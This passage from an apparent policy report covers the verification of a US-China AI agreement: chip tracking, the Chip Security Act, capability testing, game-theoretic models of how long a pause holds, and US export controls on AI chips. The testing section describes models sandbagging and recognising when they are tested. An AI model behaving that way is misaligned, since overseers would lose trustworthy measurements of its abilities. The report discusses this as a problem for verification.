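| Telling AI training from other work | 95% accurate in tests with cooperative operators, untested against deliberate evasion |
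| Confidential testing of models on secure chips | Commercial technology and a pilot project, not yet secure enough for a treaty |
| Rerunning samples of training | Research method, no reliable version for a treaty |
| Snapshot firmware, offline licensing, flexible guarantees | Designs that still need research and development |
| Joint approval of each training run by several governments | Concept only |

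The mechanisms that work today mostly count chips or rely on the operator's cooperation, while those that could hold a hostile state to a limit on training are mostly still designs. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Equipment attached to existing chips could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years. A treaty signed before these mechanisms are ready would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and switched-off chips.

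### The Chip Security Act

U.S. law may soon require some form of chip tracking. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip or a periodic audit of the buyer's site. That is looser than the location verification that supporters say the Act requires, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. ZDNet Korea adds that the text doesn't force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown, and lets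 the commerce secretary waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that audits should come at random or with very little notice, as nuclear inspections do, and that a year is too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the argument for random audits fits Shavit's scheme, in which both the snapshots and the inspections are random.

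The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes Foster's account easier to believe.

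By 4 December 2026 the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Citing unnamed sources, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The administration could still ask for changes. If the bill passes this month, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to act.

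The Act would give Washington evidence about American chips. China would have little reason to accept reports from an American company's software as proof that the United States was keeping an agreement, and the Act wouldn't cover Huawei's chips. The Act could still be useful for a later treaty, because engineers would learn how well location checks work on a large scale.

### Testing what a model can do

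Even a perfect record of how a developer trained a model would not show what the model can do. Shavit notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict a model's specific abilities from the compute used to train it. Testers measure these abilities with evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for using evaluations as verification: the testers must have the right model, the test must not expose either side's secrets, and it must measure what it is supposed to measure.

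Engineers largely know how to meet the first condition. Secure hardware can compute a hash of the model's weights and code during the test, and inspectors can compare it with a hash from the version that customers use. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, which changes the hash. A secure log could then show whether the changes were small.

Confidential Computing, a set of security features in some recent chips, could protect the secrets of both a model's developer and its tester. Each loads encrypted data, the chip runs only a program that both have approved, and only the result comes out. Britain's AISI has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. On the H100, however, the feature set works only on single chips, while the largest models run on many at once. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips could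 resist attacks by a determined state.

It is much harder to be sure that a test measures the right thing. When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have known how to bring it out. They may have had too little time or access, or nobody may have discovered the best technique yet. The developer might also have made the model underperform on purpose, or the model might do so itself, which researchers call "sandbagging".

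A model's failure on a test may be weak evidence that it lacks a capability, even if the model isn't underperforming on purpose. Suppose a model fails a simulated cyberattack ten times out of ten. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail all ten about one time in twenty, so testers can't confidently rule out that rate. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row. A rate of 1% might still be dangerous, because an attacker who ran 1,000 copies could expect ten successes.

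Repeating tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. In one experimental OpenAI training run, described in September 2025, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hold back, but testers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way in ordinary use.

Measurements can also disagree when everyone is honest. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability. AISI's similar measure uses 80%. In June 2026, METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of one, and did not consider them robust. If an agreement banned models above a certain time horizon and such values fell on both sides of the limit, each government could choose the value that suited it.

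Outsiders depend mostly on developers' own measurements of how far AI research has been automated. This is a serious gap, because Hendrycks and Khoja want to make intelligence recursion the red line for sabotage. If an American company reported that AI leads a quarter of its research, Beijing would want to know what "leads" means, who rated the work, and whether the company left out its most sensitive projects. An honest company could double the figure by changing its definition. Inspectors could ask for a fixed list of tasks and sample the records behind the ratings, but this would take them into the parts of the laboratory that the company most wants to protect.

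### What a rival could accept as proof

A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it. The rival sets new problems, and the model solves them faster than any team of people could. It is far harder to prove that a capability is absent, partly because the claim can mean several things. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that American AI can't carry out a major cyberattack without human help. It might mean that:

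1. A particular model failed the test.
2. The model would still fail with better tools or some further training.
3. No American laboratory or agency has a better model.

Beijing could accept the first claim if its own experts had helped design the test and the hashes matched. To accept the second, it would need those experts to try to improve the model themselves, perhaps in a data centre that both sides trusted. Scher and Thiergart suggest the two countries might jointly build an AI "evaluations bot" to do this and report only the result, though both would first have to trust the bot. They also warn that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that testers have brought out a model's full abilities.

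No test of one model can establish the third claim. Beijing would need evidence that the United States hadn't used enough compute to train a better one, which would again require training records, sensors and a search for hidden sites. It could also watch for effects in the outside world. A much more capable model would probably have a noticeable effect on the economy if its owner deployed it widely, but Scher and Thiergart note that two of the most worrying uses, AI research and cyber operations, may leave few visible signs.

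Governments could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on rules about procedures instead of abilities. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that, before releasing a model widely, developers must test how useful it is for making weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors can check that a developer ran the agreed test on the right model and got the reported result, even if experts disagree about what the result proves. Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing methods, which would be a natural start because neither side can accept the other's results without understanding the test.

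If an agreement limits abilities, it will need a safety margin, and that margin will shrink as models improve. Suppose the two countries consider a model dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and tests show that the best models can complete five-hour tasks. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February, new models would reach 20 hours in a little over nine months, so by October Beijing would have very little reason to be reassured by a test result from January.

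## How long an agreement on restraint can hold

A government can make an agreement with a rival it doesn't trust. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the example of American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons, noting that they relied on terms both sides could check. Gan thinks an AI agreement would have two advantages: the shared stake is large, and only two countries would have to agree at first.

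An open letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", and a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tools to make this kind of restraint possible. The usual objection is that a government may lose its lead to a foreign programme if it holds back its own companies. Mutual restraint answers this objection only if each country can detect a secret advance by the other and respond in time.

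### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in a 2020 article, which Gan summarises, that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a state's security. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees where the power comes in and how the guards work. A rival planning the sabotage that MAIM involves would want this information. If the state keeps the inspector out, its rival has less reason to believe that it is complying.

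An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating and the harm to each state from lost secrecy is smaller than the agreement's benefit. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an agreement is worth 15 to each state. Satellite photographs do only 2 in harm, but they miss too much to deter cheating. Free access for inspectors would catch cheats, but it would do 20 in harm, so neither state would sign. If hashes and trusted clusters could give inspectors almost the same confidence with a harm of 8, both states would gain from an agreement without trusting each other any more than before.

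### A long halt or a managed slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, would stop progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe. People could keep using today's models. New training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, and training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on an official list. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by early 2025.

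The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so a limit on training alone would steadily weaken. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute required about sevenfold. They would check compliance with the ban through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblower programmes. They think it helps that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

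Plan A, published in July 2026, would slow AI down without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029 and then, according to Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the plan but writes unofficially, move nearly all AI chips to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training better models, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

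| | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it bans | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Training outside audited sites or above a shared ceiling |
| What inspectors check | Chip production, every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and researchers' work | Chip production, existing chips, and training at audited sites |
| Who enforces it | A council that starts with the US and China, using sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the violator's project | Each government regulates its own companies, and a collapse of the deal destroys the newest data centres |
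| When it ends | When experts agree that superintelligence can be safe, perhaps after decades | The pause ends in 2040 in the scenario |

The main disagreement is about whether to build expert-level AI to help with safety research. Scher and colleagues, writing before Plan A appeared, considered this an irresponsible gamble because early systems might be unsafe or not good enough to solve the problem. Plan A relies on keeping the systems under guard in secure data centres. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this would not work for superintelligence, but expects it to work for AI at the level of top human experts.

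The case for moving faster is that agreements don't last. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, and an agreement would have a 71% chance of surviving five years but only a 12.5% chance of surviving 30. The estimate is a judgement, and an agreement might become more stable as governments got used to it. But a halt that needs decades to work has to survive many more changes of leadership than one that needs five years.

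### What happens to the chips if the deal fails

If chip factories keep working during a slowdown and the agreement then collapses, the world could be worse off than if there had never been an agreement, because both countries would return to racing with far more compute. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this extra compute "dry tinder". The plan still favours building the extra compute, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas, and because developers with plenty of compute can use safer but less efficient methods.

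Under Plan A, each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, neither could defend its new data centres, but each could destroy its equipment as it left to keep its rival from taking it. Both would fall back on smaller reserves of chips, agreed on beforehand. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, also mentions kill switches that the rival controls.

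Like MAIM, this arrangement depends on keeping valuable projects vulnerable, but here the owners agree to it in advance. It would still require the United States to put some of its most valuable hardware next to China. A government that doubted its own demolition plans might also try to seize the other side's data centres before the deal formally ended.

Scher and colleagues face a similar problem because their draft agreement lets existing chips keep running. They acknowledge that a country that abandoned the agreement might need little time to build superintelligence. If governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the draft keeps both, mainly because people want to keep using today's AI.

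### How much openness would give away

Plan A would make most AI research public, so that outsiders could judge whether the rules were working. Publishing it would also help anyone running a secret project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates both effects for three levels of openness.

| Level of openness | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches governments and the public |
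|---|---|---|
| Developers publish training code and algorithms but keep model weights secret | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see everything and publish edited reports | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The first figure assumes that progress comes equally from better methods and more compute, and that secret projects get 67% of the progress from methods and 10% of the progress from compute. (The post labels the 67% as the share protected, but its total is correct only if this is the share leaked.) All these numbers are guesses, but by these estimates the middle option may be a poor compromise, because it cuts the leak by about a third compared with full publication but cuts the useful information by more than half.

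Even with openness, someone must decide what the evidence means. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for resolving a dispute in which American experts think it safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese experts do not. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that people would still have to judge whether a discrepancy in the compute records was an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. Scher and colleagues do provide a council and a process for settling disputes, but a council led by two rivals could easily deadlock.

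### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

A breakout is a secret or sudden departure from an agreement to gain a lead. The response window is the time a state has to respond to a rival's breakout before the rival's gain becomes decisive. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how this window could shrink during a pause even if neither country cheats and the gap between their models stays the same.

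In Gan's model, one country leads and the other follows six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying the leader, which closes a fraction *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and slows down. With *a* constant, the number of months it needs to catch up is:

(1 / *δ*) × ln(1 + *δG* / *a*)

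The ratio *δG*/*a* compares the follower's progress from copying with its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. That requires a ratio of about 3.9, meaning copying accounts for roughly 80% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured the real share. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and think China's best company might need only about six months' work to catch up during an American pause.

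During a pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so *a* doubles every year. After two years of compliance, the follower could restart its research at four times the original speed. The ratio would fall from 3.9 to about 1, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about five months. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 5.74 months.

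### When monitoring becomes too expensive

A shorter window means that inspectors have to find a violation sooner, which makes inspection more expensive. Gan combines the catch-up times with a game in which each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other stays paused, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the simple race game.

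If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0. The threat to restart is believable because restarting gives that country 1.0 rather than 0.6. If the chance of detection is *P*, a country that cheats expects 1.0 × *P* + 3.2 × (1 − *P*). Once *P* reaches about 32%, cheating is no better than complying, which gives 2.5.

If evidence of a breakout turns up at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that inspectors find it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Deterrence requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither country will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from pausing together and from racing, so *m* can't exceed 0.0556. The shortest window that allows cooperation is therefore 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

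| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

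Changing Gan's inputs one at a time moves this date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
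| Copying provides 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

At double the cost, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, but they start with only 12. At half the cost, cooperation lasts as long as the game applies. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a breakout begun from month 31.8 onward could not succeed before both countries restarted.

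Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the risk in the game raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. In the simple race game, safety research could tempt states to race because it made racing safer too. Here, Gan assumes the follower goes back to its own weaker safety programme if the agreement fails, so only cooperation becomes safer.

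### Which results depend on the assumptions

Gan's paper is a new preprint, and its calibration is illustrative. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and then checked the output. The qualitative result rests on fairly few assumptions. If the follower's compute keeps growing while both countries' models stay the same, a later breakout will succeed sooner. The dates also depend on the six-month lag, the rate at which compute doubles, the cost of monitoring and the payoffs. Gan says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

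The standard for deterrence is also lower than many governments would accept. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable in the game, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% would require *m* to be about 0.19 at the start of the pause, and monitoring would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it is willing to pay. A government that thought a successful breakout would end its independence might well insist on the stricter standard.

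Gan assumes that a breakout is decisive if the follower overtakes the leader's paused models, giving it a lasting advantage. But in the same simulation, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still be first to build AI better than the best human scientists, because it does research much faster after restarting. If reaching that point first is what matters, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

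Gan's game assumes lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of danger, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous and the threat more believable. Under the scenario's risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that are very afraid of AI might therefore want a pause more but find it harder to enforce at first.

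Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the harm to security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspections in the game never reveal a target or a trade secret, and they never produce a false alarm. If the harm from exposure were as large as the resources used for each unit of monitoring, the total cost would double, and cooperation in Gan's example would be ruled out from the start. This omission could easily matter more than the price of equipment, since the hardware to verify Plan A would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview.

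### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Extending Gan's equations to month 60 gives a response window of only about one month. For the pause to hold that long, monitoring would have to cost roughly a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the other country would have to restart almost immediately.

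The comparison is probably too harsh on Plan A. Gan assumes that the cheat secretly restarts its whole research programme, using compute that has grown throughout the pause. Under Plan A, nearly all of that compute would be in audited data centres, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a median estimate that a competent Chinese project could hide about 0.5% of the world's total. Suppose a secret project had a hundredth of the follower's normal compute. On Gan's assumptions, it would do its own research a tenth as fast. Under the simple formula, it would take about 28 months to catch up instead of 12, even if it could copy as quickly as before. If inspectors tracked every new chip, its compute wouldn't grow either. How well inspectors can find hidden chips therefore affects how long an agreement can last as well as how much cheating it can prevent.

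Gan's pause also begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, while Plan A's begins much later, when AI matches the best human experts. Research could move much faster from that point, which would leave less time to respond.

Governments could also slow the growth in compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list caps on chip production among the measures in the draft by Scher and colleagues. In Gan's model, the response window would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing. Plan A gives up this protection in exchange for more compute for safety, so it depends much more on audits that work and on data centres that both sides can destroy.

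## How US export controls on AI chips work

Unlike an agreement on restraint, US export controls on AI chips don't need China's consent. They can restrict China's supply because American companies design most of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them rely on American technology. The controls have been in place since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

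### What an export control is

An export control requires anyone sending particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad to get a government's permission first, in the form of a licence. A sanction targets a person, company or country and may forbid almost all business with it, including the sale of harmless goods. A tariff is a tax on imports, so anyone who pays it may bring the goods in. In arms control, a state accepts a limit on itself, usually in return for a limit on its rival. China never agreed to the American chip controls, so it has no duty to admit inspectors and breaks no promise by building its own chips.

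In practice, export controls overlap with sanctions and import restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for items others can buy freely, which works much like a sanction. Its latest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

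Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on four things:

- The item. BIS gives each type of controlled item a classification number. In October 2022 it created 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).
- The destination. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
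- The end use, meaning what the buyer will do with the item.
- The end user, meaning who will use it and who owns that company.

If the Singapore office of a Chinese company had ordered H100s in 2024, the order would have needed a licence because the company had its headquarters in China, even though Singapore was not a controlled destination for these chips.

BIS decides on each application under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means it will normally refuse, and a "presumption of approval" that it will normally agree. "Case by case" leaves officials free to decide either way. In 2024 BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies from China and other D:5 countries under its end-use controls on chips, and a presumption of approval to many companies from the United States and its allies, according to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024).

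The rules also cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence to go to China. It can need another licence if its owner later sells it to a buyer in a third country (a "re-export") or in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

### Total processing performance

BIS needs a way to define an advanced chip. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

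TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 990 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so the TPP stays the same. When a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest value.

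Chip makers can design chips to stay below a fixed threshold. In October 2022, BIS began controlling chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of about 4,990. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but slower connections of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence.

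In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection speed test with a performance density test (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip designed for data centres now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could combine small chips that each fall below the 4,800 threshold. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 can together do about as much arithmetic as one H100.

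BIS also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that sellers had to notify it about before exporting. This zone began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 814 square millimetres of silicon. Its TPP was therefore 2,368 and its density 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2.

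Wherever BIS sets the threshold, chip makers benefit from making a chip slightly slower to keep a large market. Lowering the threshold would change the speed they design for and bring more ordinary products under control. TPP also doesn't measure memory speed. The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP but could read from its memory faster, at about 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Running a trained model, or inference, often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, so the H20 was much more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP.

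### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in chips. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country must instead keep "as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted exports of advanced chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes later rules that added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.

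| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to send advanced chips and some chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | BIS adds performance density, extends the chip controls to around 40 countries, and covers Chinese companies' offices anywhere |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and adds 140 organisations to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing, and a separate rule for chip factories |
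| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that H20 exports to China need a licence |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Nvidia says it will get H20 licences, and Trump says the government will take 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Trump says he will allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and BIS begins to review such applications case by case |
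| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips in foreign data centres and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these measures. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners. Many other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Smaller buyers could have received up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. Industry and several allied governments protested. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it, and took 18 months to replace it.

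In April 2025, the government took another approach to a chip designed to fit under a threshold, the H20. It told Nvidia directly that the company needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Three months later, Nvidia said it would receive the licences after all.

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP, which is more than three times the basic limit. To permit sales, BIS kept that limit and the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. A change in review policy can therefore matter more than a change in the threshold, even though it does not appear in the list of controlled items.

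### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on a chip without owning it. The October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't expressly say whether this included renting out a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them in other countries. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to serve these companies.

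The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). It is an "interim final rule", so it binds companies immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

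Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know that it is going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a D:5 country. In H100s, the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. It takes fewer chips to reach the threshold if they are faster.

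At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 50 years to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. The rule therefore does not affect small customers but covers anyone renting enough compute to train a frontier model. But 760 H100s draw less than a megawatt, far too little for satellite images to reveal, so enforcement has to rely on companies' records.

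### How the threshold applies

A data centre can't avoid the threshold by dividing chips between connected buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites connected so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The rule is less clear when a site has several Chinese customers. If a site rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each gets about 6.3 million TPP, but together they get 12.6 million. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether to add these amounts together.

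Renting chips across several unconnected data centres may be a larger gap. If one Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of ten such data centres, every site would stay below 12 million TPP, but the company would have 7,000 in total. It would lack the fast connections between sites that training usually needs, and BIS might treat the sites as linked if the company made them work together. Still, better methods of distributed training would make this arrangement more attractive.

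The control also applies after a chip has arrived. If a data centre in Japan buys chips for Japanese customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved. Whoever possesses the chips at that point must get the licence, including a company that took no part in the original export. A company also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made server. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a seller who knows of the forbidden use cannot claim this exemption.

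"Knowledge" in these rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. A chip seller must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This is a sensible way to stop sellers from avoiding questions, but it depends on the answers being true, and a Chinese company that rents through a convincing front in another country could pass the checks.

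BIS will review licence applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting some, though the rule doesn't list the factors BIS will consider. There is also an exemption for computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users of online shops or social media. Companies must file a report to get this exemption, and someone would have to check that the report was accurate, because the same chips could train a language model.

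### Existing customers and the claim about 2023

Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that a company must have the licence by then, not merely have applied, and that the provision does not define "significant volume". Nobody yet knows what will happen to a company whose application is still pending. The rule mentions "future export restrictions" for those who miss the deadline, while Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* lists fines, criminal charges and a place on a trade blacklist as possible penalties.

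BIS also maintains that some rentals were already illegal under the 2023 rule. It considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to disclose their violations.

This older test can catch cases that the new threshold misses. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s gets 60% of the capacity but only 9.5 million TPP. A Chinese customer using 1,000 of a site's 100,000 H100s would have 1% of the capacity, but its 15.8 million TPP would bring it under the new rule.

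Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and companies can cite BIS's earlier conduct to dispute them. When BIS issued the 2023 rules, it asked the public how to address cloud computing, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023). In May 2025, it described supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms as a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag calls for further checks, which suggests BIS did not then regard all such business as forbidden.

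### Five more countries and the chip factories

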